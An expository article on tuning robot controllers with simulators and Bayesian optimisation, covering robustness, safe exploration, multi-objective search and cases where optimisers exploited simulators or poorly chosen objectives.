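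Suppose a floor is equally likely to be slippery or rough. One gait scores 1.0 on slippery floors and 0 on rough ones, a second does the reverse, and a third scores 0.7 on both. The third is the best choice because it averages 0.7, while the other two average 0.5. A search in a simulator that models only one type of floor will always pick the gait specialised for that floor and report a score of 1.0. The bias is 0.3, the difference between that score and the best gait's average.

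With seven simulators, the best simulated score averages 0.73 and the bias falls to 0.03. Muratore and colleagues prove that adding simulators never increases the bias. But a small bias does not mean the search has found a robust policy. In this example, at least five of the seven floors are alike 45% of the time, and the search then still picks a specialised gait.

The team used reinforcement learning to train neural-network policies for two real machines, a tilting plate that keeps a ball at its centre and a cart that balances a pole. Policies trained in a single simulator set to the manufacturer's values solved both tasks in simulation. On the real machines, they failed in every run with the cart and in all but two runs with the plate (40 per policy). Policies trained on many varied simulators mostly worked on both machines.

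All the policies lost more performance on the cart than on the plate, which the team attributes to effects missing from the simulator, such as heavy wear on a plastic gear. Adding simulators cannot correct an error they all share. The team's stopping rule has the same limitation. It compares a policy with others trained on new simulators and ends training once their advantage is small. The rule relies on the real robot resembling one of the simulators the engineer might have drawn.

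### How much to vary the simulator

*Domain randomisation* means training a policy on varied simulators. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) lists the usual things to vary, including mass, friction, motor strength, delays, sensor noise and outside pushes. It warns that too much variation produces a policy that is cautious even on a robot that matches the engineer's best estimate. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025), a humanoid's error in forward speed was lowest after training with intermediate ranges, at 0.20 m/s, compared with 0.35 m/s with narrow ranges and 0.27 m/s with wide ones.

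Randomisation also works better when the simulator is already good. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes a 2018 project on a four-legged robot in which randomising the dynamics was not enough. The researchers first had to improve their model of the motors, and then randomised only what they remained unsure about. The same review mentions BayRn, a method that uses Bayesian optimisation to choose the randomisation ranges, judging each choice by how well the resulting policy scores on the real robot.

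### Behaviour trees for a peg and a block

In *Skill-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning of Industrial Robot Tasks* (2022), Mayr, Ahmad and colleagues applied Bayesian optimisation with randomised simulators to a seven-jointed KUKA arm. The two tasks were inserting a peg into a hole and pushing a heavy block into a corner. Both involve contact, which simulators model less reliably than free movement.

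The arm's policy was a *behaviour tree*, a branching diagram that determines which action a robot performs next. At regular intervals, a signal called a tick travels from the root through the branches. The branches end in actions, such as moving the arm, and conditions, such as whether the peg is in the hole. Each returns success or failure, and an action can also return "running" if it hasn't finished. A sequence node passes the tick to its branches in order and fails as soon as one fails. A selector node moves on to the next branch when one fails, and fails only if they all do. An operator can read the tree to see what the arm will do, which is hard with a neural network.

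A planning program built each tree from the operator's goal and left a few numbers open for tuning. To insert the peg, the arm moved above the box, pressed down and circled until the peg dropped in.

| | Peg insertion | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Insert a peg into a hole whose radius is 1.5 mm larger | Move a 2.5 kg triangular block about 0.43 m and turn it 26° |
| Objectives | Successful insertion, low applied force | Accurate final position, low applied force |
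| Policy parameters | Downward force, radius of the search circle, search speed | Two horizontal offsets for the start of the push and two for its end |
| Criterion for success | Peg more than 10 mm deep | Block within 10 mm and 5° of the goal |
| Average number of points on the front | 6.1 | 8.3 |

The optimiser tried 400 settings in each search and ran each setting in seven simulated worlds, for a total of 2,800 runs per search. The team repeated each search ten times. The worlds differed in the arm's starting position and in the location of the box, or of the block and its goal. These locations varied with a standard deviation of 7 mm. This variation prepares a policy for a box that is slightly out of place, but not for a surface with more friction than the simulator assumes.

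The optimiser drew random weights for the two objectives before choosing each setting, a strategy similar to ParEGO's. There was no limit on force. An operator saw the finished Pareto front, could replay its policies in simulation, and then picked one to run on the real arm.

For comparison, six robot operators tuned the same parameters by hand on the real arm. They aimed mainly for settings that worked reliably, and secondarily for low forces. Tuning for the peg took them 32 minutes and 39 trials on average. The team then tested the settings from five starting positions used in training and ten new ones. The operators' settings inserted the peg 52.2% of the time, not much better than the 41% for random settings. The best learned policies succeeded 96% of the time. The operators also chose 16.6% more force on average, and the learned policies' successful insertions were 18.1% faster.

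The gap in success is large, but the comparison somewhat favours the learned policies because it compares the best of them with the average operator. The result is still good evidence of transfer, since the policies had never run on the real arm before.

The push was easier to tune by hand. The operators needed about 16 minutes and 11 trials, and four of the six found settings that worked from every starting position. The other two operators' settings succeeded 50% and 17% of the time. Mayr and colleagues report that a policy from their front did better than the operators' settings, but there was less room for improvement than with the peg.

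### A force score without a force sensor

Neither task's force objective came from a force sensor. For the peg, the score added up the force that the controller commanded. For the push, the team inferred force from the gap between the position that the controller asked for and the position that the arm reached. The controller makes the arm behave roughly like a spring,

F ≈ K × (commanded position − actual position),

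where K is the stiffness. With a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, for example, a gap of 2 cm would mean a force of about 10 newtons. The score added up the gap over the whole push, so a gap of 1 cm lasting two seconds counted the same as a gap of 10 cm lasting a fifth of a second. The second push would be ten times as forceful at its peak. A policy with a good score could still damage a fragile part with one short, hard contact.

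Some policies on the push front were so gentle that the push failed. A robot that barely touches the block gets an excellent force score. If no other setting has a better one, nothing can dominate that policy, so it belongs on the front. Here an operator can see the problem and choose another point. A constraint on the block's final position would have removed these policies from the front.

### When tuning for one task goes too far

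A follow-up study found signs that the optimiser had exploited the simulator. Ahmad, Mayr and Krueger (2023), in *Learning to Adapt the Parameters of Behavior Trees and Motion Generators*, wanted to avoid a new search every time the block's start or goal changed. They ran simulated searches for 20 variations of the task and kept the results of every setting tried. They then trained a Gaussian process to predict the score from the policy parameters and the task variation, and a classifier to predict whether the push would succeed. For a new variation, the computer looked for parameters with a high predicted score, minus a penalty if the classifier predicted failure. This took about five seconds, compared with about 20 minutes for a new search.

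In simulation, the new searches did better, solving 97% of unseen variations against 86% for the model. On the real arm the order reversed, and the model had both the higher success rate and the smaller final error:

| How the push parameters were chosen | Median position error in simulation | Median position error on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| New search for that variation | 2 mm | 10 mm |
| Model trained on other variations | 6 mm | 9 mm |
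| Copied from the most similar known variation | 11 mm | 16 mm |

Ahmad and colleagues suggest that a search dedicated to one variation can exploit the simulator fully, unlike a model that has to cover many. They also noticed that, under the model's policies, the robot kept farther from the block while approaching it and collided with it less often.

The explanation is plausible but unproven. The difference on the real arm was only 1 mm, and the ranges of results overlapped. An extra real-world error of about 10 mm hides the difference between 2 mm and 6 mm, so some of the loss would have occurred without any exploitation, but that error alone would not have made the new searches fall behind. In a second task, steering around an obstacle without touching it, results on the real arm were close to those in simulation for both approaches, which fits the idea that the errors lay in the simulated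 contact.

### Using simulated results as a first guess

An engineer can also continue the search on the real robot and use the simulator only to decide where to begin. *Learning Skill-based Industrial Robot Tasks with User Priors* (Mayr, Hvarfner and colleagues, 2022) does this by multiplying the acquisition function by a *user prior*, a function that is large where good settings seem likely. The prior's influence fades as real trials accumulate, so a wrong guess slows the search but does not permanently exclude good settings. An operator can supply the prior, or it can be built from a simulated search by placing a bell-shaped bump on each point of the simulated Pareto front.

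The team tested both priors on the real arm, with four searches for each method. The tasks were peg insertion and moving around an obstacle, for which the team replaced an engine block with an object that would not damage the arm. With either prior, the optimiser needed less than 30% of the usual number of settings to match a search without one. The priors also made the searches gentler:

| Measure during the search | No prior | Prior from simulation | Prior from an operator |
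|---|---|---|---|
| Average force in the peg task, compared with no prior | – | 32% lower | 47% lower |
| Times an operator had to step in after a forceful collision | 24.25 | 4.5 | 10.75 |

A prior built from a single simulated run prevented about four in five of the serious collisions. This made the search much safer in practice, but it was not safe optimisation, because each search still had several forceful collisions and nothing limited their number. The benefit depends on the prior being roughly right. When the team placed the prior at the edge of the search space in simulation, the search recovered quickly on the peg task but did worse on the others. A prior from a badly wrong simulator might lead a real robot towards collisions.

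Other methods keep simulated and real results in one surrogate model. Zhao, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Learning of Vehicle Controller Parameters via Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, use an autoregressive Gaussian process, which commonly has the form

J_real(θ) = ρ J_sim(θ) + d(θ).

The model learns the scale factor ρ and the correction d from real trials. A few trials can reveal the correction if it varies slowly over the search space, and the team reports finding good vehicle controllers after very few real experiments. However, so few trials could miss simulator errors that change abruptly from one setting to the next.

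### A pendulum tuned for performance and robustness

Randomisation requires the engineer to decide in advance how wrong the simulator might be. Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe (2019), in *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization*, instead made tolerance of errors a second objective. They tuned a controller to keep a small Furuta pendulum, a pole on a rotating arm, upright, a task also used to test GoSafe. The controller sets the motor voltage from two angles and two speeds, each multiplied by one of the four policy parameters. The performance score penalises high voltage and movement away from the upright position.

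For robustness, the team borrowed two measures from control engineering:

- The *gain margin* is how far the controller's output can be scaled up or down before the robot becomes unstable. If a controller still balances the pole with 40% of its intended voltage but not with less, its lower gain margin is 0.4. Smaller values are better.
- The *delay margin* is the longest delay in the sensor readings at which the controller still keeps the robot stable.

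Engineers usually calculate these margins from equations of motion, but Turchetta's team estimated them from trials. To find a delay margin, the computer adds an artificial delay to the readings and checks whether the controller still works. A binary search over seven possible delays from 10 to 70 milliseconds takes three checks, starting with 40 and then trying 20 or 60 depending on the result. Each check consisted of five runs of five seconds, and the controller passed if the pole stayed within 4° of upright and the arm within 8° of its target throughout the last second of every run. The same procedure works for gain margins.

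The optimiser used expected hypervolume improvement and a correlated surrogate model for the two objectives. Working controllers had performance scores between −20 and 0, while failing ones scored as low as −500, so the differences between working controllers would have taken up only 4% of a linear scale. The team had to rescale performance so that these differences took up half the range.

### Controllers that took more than five seconds to fail

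The team discarded some controllers that seemed to have good delay margins but were unstable in longer simulations. A five-second trial is too short to reveal a slow drift. If a pole starts half a degree from upright and its error doubles every two seconds, it is 2.8° off after five seconds and passes. By 11 seconds it is more than 20° off, which counted as a failure in the tests on the real pendulum.

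Even if such controllers are rare, they are likely to appear on the Pareto front, just as lucky runs are. The fault lay in the measurement rather than the simulated physics. To address this, the team ran longer simulations only for controllers with good margins, which takes much less computation than lengthening every trial.

### Results on the real pendulum

The team trained five controllers in simulation with each method, trying 200 settings per search, and ran each controller five times on the real pendulum in four conditions. For the two robust methods, they picked a controller near the bend of each front, where neither objective was extreme. The table shows the share of the 25 runs that failed, with the average score in brackets:

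| Test after training in simulation | Performance only | Performance and delay margin | Performance and gain margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 80% (−0.150) | 32% (−0.044) | 0% (−0.003) |
| Noise added to the motor | 80% (−0.151) | 20% (−0.038) | 0% (−0.013) |
| Noise added to the sensors | 80% (−0.151) | 20% (−0.063) | 0% (−0.057) |
| Pendulum 2 g heavier | 100% (−0.185) | 84% (−0.126) | 0% (−0.004) |

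When controllers tuned only for performance failed, they failed after about one second. Those tuned with the delay margin took 3.2 to 4.6 seconds on average to fail, so some may have had the slow drift that short trials miss.

The lower gain margin was clearly the more useful measure here. The team suggests that its estimates were less noisy. It may also have matched the simulator's error better. Because the performance score penalises voltage, a search for performance alone favours controllers that push only just hard enough in simulation. Those controllers won't push hard enough if the real motor is weaker or has more friction to overcome. A controller that can balance the pole with much less than its intended voltage can better tolerate these differences.

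The 25 runs in each cell come from five controllers, so they are not independent. If the gain-margin method produced a bad controller 45% of the time, it would produce five good ones in a row about 5% of the time. The difference from the performance-only method is too large to dismiss as luck, but the 0% failure rate does not show that failures are rare.

The team then trained controllers directly on the pendulum, trying 70 settings with each method. This time there was only one controller per method, again with five runs in each condition:

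| Test after training on the real pendulum | Performance only | Performance and gain margin |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum 5 g heavier | 0% (−0.101) | 0% (−0.031) |
| Pendulum 9 g heavier | 100% (−0.669) | 0% (−0.026) |
| Pendulum 10 g heavier and 8 cm longer | 100% (−0.711) | 0% (−0.026) |
| Pendulum 5 g heavier, with motor and sensor noise | 0% (−0.259) | 0% (−0.366) |

Turchetta and colleagues write that the robust controller consistently outperformed the other, but in the last test neither controller failed and the robust one scored lower. This is probably because controllers with a large reserve react strongly to small errors, so they turn sensor noise into unnecessary voltage. The gain margin measures tolerance of a weak motor, not of noisy sensors. With only one controller per method, none of these differences can be separated from the luck of a single search, though the failures with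 9 and 10 extra grams are consistent with the simulated part of the study.

Measuring a margin on a real machine can also be dangerous. The binary search finds the longest tolerable delay by trying delays that are too long, so the robot has to become unstable during the test. A small pendulum can survive hundreds of falls, but a drone could crash on each failed check, so an engineer would have to estimate its margins in simulation or stop the search well before the stability limit.

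### Picking the compromise on the robot

A front found in simulation may differ from the front on the real robot, because the simulator's errors affect some policies more than others. It therefore helps to choose the compromise between objectives once the robot is running. *AMOR* (2025) does this with reinforcement learning instead of Bayesian optimisation. It trains one neural network on seven objectives, including smoothness and how closely the upper and lower body follow a reference motion. The network takes the objectives' weights as inputs, so an operator can change them without retraining it.

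On a real two-legged robot with 20 joints, equal weights produced much more jitter than in simulation. Raising the weight on smoothness reduced the jitter and brought the real movements closer to the simulated ones. The simulated fronts showed that this also made the lower body follow its reference less accurately. The robot could then perform demanding motions that an earlier controller with fixed weights could not.

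*Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates the choice of balance between moving well and keeping the load in place for a four-legged robot that carries loose objects on its back. A second component adjusts this balance as the robot walks. In simulation, the network produced a continuous range of compromises only when the weighting for keeping the load in place was at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some lower weightings are unsuitable for continuous use, but they give the second component more behaviours to choose from.

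Both systems need far more simulated experience than the searches on the KUKA arm did. With Bayesian optimisation, an engineer can get part of the same benefit by running several policies from the simulated front on the robot, starting with the gentlest, and using their real scores to choose one. Mayr's fronts have six to eight points, so this would take fewer trials than the operators used to tune the arm by hand.

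## Experiments that tune the robot itself

When every trial runs on the real robot, the optimiser cannot exploit a simulator's errors. But hardware searches tend to stop after a few dozen trials, and a team can rarely repeat a whole search enough times to learn how often it goes wrong.

### A snake robot with two objectives

The earliest multi-objective robot study that Stenger and colleagues cite is by Tesch and colleagues, who in 2013 tuned a snake robot for speed and for a steady head, which carries the camera. The robot moves by passing waves along its body, and the fastest waves also tend to swing the head, so one gait is unlikely to be best at both. The team therefore used expected hypervolume improvement. A snake robot also suits a search without safety limits because it lies on the ground and cannot fall over.

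Ariizumi and colleagues returned to the snake robot in 2017, again using expected hypervolume improvement, but dropped the usual assumption that every gait is equally noisy. Suppose two gaits both average 0.30 m/s, but the standard deviation between runs is 0.01 m/s for one and 0.04 m/s for the other, roughly the range that Calandra's team saw on Fox. The steady gait will exceed 0.33 m/s about once in 740 runs, and the erratic one almost once in four. An optimiser that assumes equal noise is therefore likely to put the erratic gait on the Pareto front, especially with two objectives, because a lucky result on either one can put it there.

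Modelling each gait's noise separately takes more trials because the model has more to estimate. Stenger and colleagues recommend assuming at first that all gaits are equally noisy, and repeating the first setting a few times to estimate roughly how large the noise is. This is sensible for a short search, but repeating one steady gait does not show how erratic the others are.

### A quadrotor with and without the right limit

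Berkenkamp and colleagues tested SafeOpt-MC on a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small commercial quadrotor, while overhead cameras tracked its position. They tuned two parameters at a time and fixed the settings of the surrogate model before the first flight. In the first three searches, the drone had five seconds to move one metre sideways and settle.

| Task | Limits during the search | Result |
|---|---|---|
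| One-metre move, linear controller | Score not much worse than at the start | No violation in 30 trials |
| One-metre move, nonlinear controller | Position error only | Serious crash |
| The same move and controller | Position error, and rotation of at most 0.5 rad/s | Search stopped expanding before it broke a limit |
| Circle at 1 m/s | Position error of at most 0.2 m, and rotation of at most 0.5 rad/s | No violation |
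| Faster circles | The same | No violation reported, up to 1.8 m/s |

The algorithm chose among 10,000 combinations of the linear controller's two gains. It began with three closely spaced trials near the starting gains, then tried settings farther away, and finally took finer steps around the best one. The original controller was stable but performed poorly, while the tuned one moved the drone quickly and smoothly. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* reports what appears to be the same 30 flights, so the two papers together provide only one clean search.

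According to that earlier paper, an ordinary Bayesian search would have started with both gains at 0.1, where the model was most uncertain, and this controller is unstable. The comparison slightly overstates SafeOpt's advantage, because the team deliberately included gains they knew would crash the drone, which an engineer would normally exclude before starting.

The two parameters tuned for the nonlinear controller were a time constant, which sets how quickly the drone responds, and a damping ratio. The search started from a time constant of 0.9 seconds and, with a limit on position error alone, the algorithm classified values as short as 0.3 seconds as safe. Fast responses amplify sensor noise, and the team ended the search after the first serious crash. Requiring a minimum score had been enough for the linear controller because that score also penalised tilt, rotation and control effort.

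The team then added the limit on peak rotation, 0.5 rad/s. The drone can hardly make the move with a peak below 0.4 rad/s, so the margin is about 0.1 rad/s at best. With the model as configured and β = 2, a setting that always measured 0.4 would need about five trials before its upper bound fell below 0.5, or fewer if nearby trials supplied some of the information. Within these limits, the team found that more damping allowed a slightly faster response.

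In the circle task, the starting controller lagged so far behind its moving target that the drone flew too small a circle. The search corrected this without breaking a limit. The team then treated flying speed as a context. By always choosing the highest speed for which the model already predicted a safe setting, they raised it from 1 to 1.8 m/s. Beyond that, the drone could not stay close enough to the target. The best settings also became gentler as the speed rose.

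Berkenkamp and colleagues' method comes close to a search with several objectives, though they do not describe it that way. For each speed, the algorithm looks for the most accurate safe flight, and the results show the trade-off between speed and accuracy. They considered adding speed to the objective but decided against it, because the algorithm would then have explored the safe settings at every speed and needed more flights.

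### What thirty clean trials can show

If every trial has the same chance p of breaking a limit, independently of the others, then n trials all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Thirty flights without a violation are therefore compatible with a violation rate of up to about 3/30, or 10%, per flight.

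Even this conclusion is too strong, because the 30 flights were not independent. The algorithm chose them all using the same kernel and β, so an error in either would have affected many flights at once. The safety theorem also applies to whole searches, so the linear test counts as only one observation. The approximation 3/n is inaccurate when n is this small. By the exact formula, one search without a failure rules out only failure rates above 95%, and five such searches rule out only those above 45%.

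When Fiedler and colleagues tested β = 2 on artificial functions, 3.95% of their searches included an unsafe trial. If drones behaved like those functions, a single search would have no unsafe trials 96% of the time, and five in a row would have none 82% of the time. The quadrotor's record is thus about what one would expect from β = 2, a rule of thumb that failed when researchers could repeat it thousands of times. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of searches include an unsafe trial, a team would need 299 searches without one, or nearly 9,000 flights at 30 per search.

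A single violation can be more informative than many clean runs, because it shows that at least one assumption was wrong.

### A racing car that broke its limits

Wischnewski and colleagues reported in 2019 that an autonomous racing car broke its safety limits while they were tuning it with a safe search. They had set β to 2, chosen a kernel that allows fairly rough functions, given it short length-scales and fixed the model's settings in advance. These are all common choices in safe tuning, and short length-scales normally make a search more careful, but Stenger and colleagues attribute the violations to badly chosen settings of the Gaussian process.

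Short length-scales make the search more cautious, but other hyperparameters can cancel this effect. Suppose an engineer sets the prior standard deviation to half its true value. Far from any trial, every interval is then half as wide as it should be, so β = 2 works like β = 1. The chance that a robot setting at the edge of the safe set breaks the limit rises from 2.3% to 16%.

Berkenkamp and colleagues avoided refitting the model as data arrived, because the algorithm uses the model to decide where to collect data, and a wrong model can steer the search away from the trials that would reveal the error. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* suggests erring on the side of caution with large variances and short length-scales, and accepting that the search will need more trials. This helps only if the engineer knows what counts as large for the robot in question.

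Robots probably break their safety limits during tuning more often than published results show. A team whose robot does so early on may correct the model, start again and publish only the search that worked.

### A motion system that is noisier at some settings

On some machines a violation ruins the work in progress. In *Safe Risk-averse Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning* (2023), König, Ozols and colleagues applied safe tuning to a linear axis for semiconductor manufacturing, which measures its position to the nanometre. Even one trial with strong vibration is unacceptable while such an axis is operating. They tuned four numbers in its controller and compared the result with that of the manufacturer's automatic tuning routine.

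Their method, RAGoOSE, looks for a controller that performs well and also performs consistently. It runs each chosen setting several times to estimate both the average score and the variance between runs. It then fits three Gaussian processes, one each for the average score, the variance and the constrained quantity. The next target is the setting with the highest value of

(μ_J + βσ_J) − a (μ_v − βσ_v),

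where J marks the model of the score, v marks the model of the variance, and a sets how much the engineer dislikes inconsistency. For example, a controller might average 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.30 between runs, and another might average 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.05. If their averages and variances are known exactly and a = 1, they rate 0.81 and 0.85, so the consistent controller wins. With a = 0, the erratic one does.

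RAGoOSE runs the target setting if the upper bound on its constrained quantity is within the limit. Otherwise, it runs the closest safe setting that might help to show that the target is also safe. It expands its safe set only towards settings that look promising, whereas SafeOpt expands wherever it can. When the search ends, RAGoOSE recommends a setting based on the lower bound on the score and the upper bound on the variance, so that the choice is pessimistic about both.

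König and colleagues first tested RAGoOSE on an artificial function with three equally good settings, one of which broke the limit and another of which was very noisy. Over 30 searches, 0.03% of RAGoOSE's trials broke the limit, compared with 0.07% for GoOSE, an earlier safe method that ignores differences in noise, and 7.90% for a constrained method that permits violations. The difference between the first two may be luck, since each percentage represents only a handful of trials, but the gap to 7.90% is clearly real. The noise variance at RAGoOSE's final settings was also about 40% lower than at GoOSE's. However, each setting took ten runs, so a search of 30 settings would need 300.

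RAGoOSE applies its risk aversion only to the score. The team did not model how noise in the constrained quantity varies between settings, and the step that expands the safe set ignores this variation too. On an axis that must never vibrate strongly, noise in the measured vibration arguably matters most. The team used β = 3. If the vibration measurements at some setting were twice as noisy as the model assumed, then after many runs there the interval would be half as wide as it should be, and β = 3 would work like β = 1.5. The risk of breaking the constraint at the edge of the safe set would rise from 0.1% to 6.7%.

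### Hundreds of parameters

The quadrotor searches tuned two parameters and the axis search tuned four. SafeOpt's grid becomes unmanageable well before a robot has dozens of parameters, so methods for larger policies have to compromise, and most give up part of the safety requirement.

Fröhlich, Zeilinger and Klenske (2020), in *Cautious Bayesian Optimization for Efficient and Scalable Policy Search*, start from a policy that already works, perhaps one trained in simulation, and let the search move only a short way from settings it has tried. A setting θ is eligible for the next trial if

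σ(θ) ≤ γ σ_f,

where σ_f is the prior standard deviation and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineer picks. With γ = 1 the search is an ordinary one. With γ = 0.5, low noise and the kernel used for Fox, the first step can cover at most 0.54 length-scales. The region grows as trials accumulate, so the search can still travel a long way in the end. The team reports that this works with more than 100 parameters, and their tests included moving an inverted-pendulum controller from simulation to reality. Stenger's survey names work by Fröhlich's group as the hardware case with the most parameters its authors know of.

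Short steps reduce the risk of damage. If the score changes by at most L per unit of distance, the next trial can be worse than the nearest earlier one by at most L times the longest permitted step. But Fröhlich and colleagues rightly distinguish this caution from safety. With fixed model settings, σ(θ) does not depend on the scores, so the search may step as far from a gait that almost made the robot fall as from one that worked well, and may step towards gaits that do make it fall.

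Wei, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems*, keep an explicit safety limit but relax it. Their method, HdSafeBO, compresses the parameters into fewer numbers while roughly preserving the distances between settings, then searches a small region around the best safe setting found so far. The engineer chooses the probability p with which each trial must be safe, and the algorithm accepts a setting if

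μ_g(θ) − β σ_g(θ) ≤ λ, with β = Φ⁻¹(1 − p).

For p = 0.2, β is 0.84, and the algorithm may run a setting whose predicted chance of being safe is only 20%. For p = 0.9, β is −1.28, which makes the rule pessimistic, like SafeOpt's. The optimism that makes HdSafeBO efficient requires the user to accept a chance of safety below 50% in each trial.

On artificial functions with 1,000 parameters, 81% of HdSafeBO's trials were safe, compared with 77% or 78% for five other methods. SafeOpt could not get beyond its starting points. HdSafeBO also tuned a policy for making a simulated human arm with 55 muscles turn a bottle upright and hold it. The policy had 3,575 parameters, which the team reduced to 325 by grouping muscles that tend to act together.

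The real-world test was on a paraplegic patient rather than a robot. The patient had an implant with 16 electrical contacts on the spinal cord, and the team searched for stimulation patterns that would activate one leg muscle without activating the others. After 132 starting patterns based on clinical experience, they ran 504 trials over a month. Control improved for seven of the eight muscles. Three patterns counted as unsafe because they caused large leg movements, but they caused no pain or injury.

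Three violations in 504 trials is a rate of 0.6%, with a 95% upper limit of about 1.5% if the trials were independent. This is far lower than one would expect from the acceptance rule alone, probably largely because the clinicians' knowledge had already confined the search to plausible patterns. Wei and colleagues warn that the method's optimism may lead to more unsafe trials on an unexplored problem. Tuning a humanoid robot with hundreds of untested parameters would be such a problem.

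A compromise is to search along one line through the parameter space at a time. According to Wei and colleagues, this approach, called LineBO, can handle up to 40 parameters. Stenger and colleagues list its hardware application as a free-electron laser, which cannot fall and damage itself as a legged robot can.

### What 110 hardware studies tuned

To see how typical these experiments are, Stenger and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of leading robotics and control journals and conferences for the phrase "Bayesian optimization". They kept studies published by 2025 in which every trial ran on real hardware, and added some from other venues without claiming to cover those venues fully. This gave 110 papers. The search could have missed studies that describe the same method in other words, and companies that tune their own machines seldom publish.

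The survey sorts the papers by the problem they solved, and a paper can appear in more than one row:

| Problem | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One objective, no extensions | 57 | Fox, the walking robot |
| Safe exploration | 16 | Quadrotor |
| Unknown constraints | 10 | Computer-controlled milling machine |
| Settings that depend on a context | 9 | Quadrotor at several speeds |
| Several objectives | 7 | Snake robot |
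| Crash constraints | 5 | Solo, the jumping robot |
| People's choices between behaviours | 3 | Surgical system |

More than half of the teams gave the optimiser no learned limit on damage, so they had to rely on narrow parameter ranges, sturdy machines or an operator ready to press the stop button.

Two of the seven papers with several objectives are on snake robots. Others are on a combustion engine, a plasma device for medical treatment, and a pendulum that Turchetta's team tuned for performance and robustness. The two most recent robot studies among the seven are by Okada and colleagues (2023), on a robot that wipes surfaces, and by Hossen and colleagues (2025), on TurtleBot 3, a small wheeled robot.

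The survey's table lists none of the seven multi-objective papers under safe exploration, unknown constraints or crash constraints, but it may be incomplete. The survey's text cites a 2017 study of a tracked robot by Kato and colleagues both for using expected hypervolume improvement on real hardware and for using a classifier to predict which settings would fail, while the table lists it only under crash constraints. If the text is right, eight papers had several objectives, and one of them also learned to avoid crashes.

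The text also describes the study by Hossen and colleagues as tuning a robot's whole guidance, navigation and control software in simulation. If so, the study does not belong in a count of hardware searches, and the total returns to seven. Other slips include listing a laser-plasma accelerator among the walking and crawling robots. The counts are good enough to show what is common and what is rare, but differences of one or two are not meaningful.

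Even with Kato's study included, no paper in the survey combines several objectives with a requirement that every trial be safe. A crash constraint is much weaker, because the classifier learns from crashes. The gap does not prove that the combination is especially hard. If teams chose their extensions at random, about one of the seven papers would be expected to use safe exploration as well, and there would be roughly a one-in-three chance that none did. Some teams have combined safe exploration with other extensions. Berkenkamp's team used it with contexts, and in 2024 Holzapfel and colleagues used it with a model that adapts when a quadrotor's dynamics change.

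The safe studies share several weaknesses. At least four of the 16 set β to 2 and at least two set it to 3, all by rule of thumb, which means the proof usually no longer holds. At least eight fixed the model's settings before the search. Both the safe studies and other hardware studies usually tune policies with fewer than ten parameters, while research on high-dimensional methods commonly tunes more than 100 in simulation.

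Fixed settings are a reasonable response to the danger of refitting, but Stenger and colleagues point out that it is often unclear how to choose them for a machine whose behaviour is truly unknown. They call for someone to demonstrate, on something beyond a laboratory test rig, how an engineer can choose both β and the model's settings before the first trial.

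## Objectives that can be met without serving their purpose

An engineer who chose β and the model's settings perfectly could still get a policy that nobody wants, because the optimiser works only from the scores, which the engineer picked as stand-ins for something harder to measure. Researchers have collected many cases of robots that behaved badly despite scoring well, though most come from search methods other than Bayesian optimisation.

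### A robot that walked on its elbows

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes a well-known case involving a six-legged robot that was meant to keep walking after it lost a leg or a motor. Nobody gave the robot the objective of using its feet as little as possible, though the case sounds as if it met that objective by cheating.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a search for a wide variety of gaits for a six-legged robot. The team classified each gait by the share of time that each foot spent on the ground. With five levels per foot, from 0% to 100%, there were 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that makes random changes to the best solutions found so far, searched in simulation for the fastest gait for each combination. The team expected it to find no gait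 with all six feet at 0%, but it found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The simulation excluded the first few tenths of a second, so foot contact before the flip did not count.

Lehman and colleagues class this gait as an unexpected but valid solution rather than as a case of a badly specified objective. That seems right, because the team wanted variety, and a robot with damaged feet might need such a gait. The same gait would have been a failure if an engineer had rewarded low foot contact to reduce wear on the legs, because the elbows would have taken the load instead.

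Evolutionary search found the elbow walk. The team used Bayesian optimisation after the real robot was damaged, to choose which of about 13,000 stored gaits to try next. It typically found a good one after about eight trials and one minute, and could in principle have picked the elbow walk from the stored gaits. When the team applied ordinary Bayesian optimisation directly to the 36 gait parameters, it found no working gait.

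### Good scores for bad behaviour

Lehman and colleagues also describe clear failures. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated creatures together, and scored the creatures by their average speed over ten seconds. Some grew tall and rigid and fell over, which gave them a high speed on the way down. Peter Krcah later tried to evolve jumping, and at first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some became towers that never moved. To fix this, Krcah then scored the height reached by the block that had started nearest the ground, but the search produced long poles that somersaulted and swung their lower ends into the air, and the best scores rose almost tenfold.

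An engineer who tunes a finished robot cannot change its body, so those tricks are unavailable. A more recent case needed only one joint. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, trained a simulated humanoid, 1.91 metres tall, by reinforcement learning. Bora removed a penalty on waist rotation because it came from the settings for a robot that turns at the hips instead. Afterwards the waist stayed twisted at its 45° limit in every step of the simulation. The logged figures gave no warning:

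| | Waist twisted to its limit | Corrected policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 27.4 | 25.7 |
| Falls | 2.8% | 5.3% |

Anyone comparing the two policies by these numbers would have picked the twisted one.

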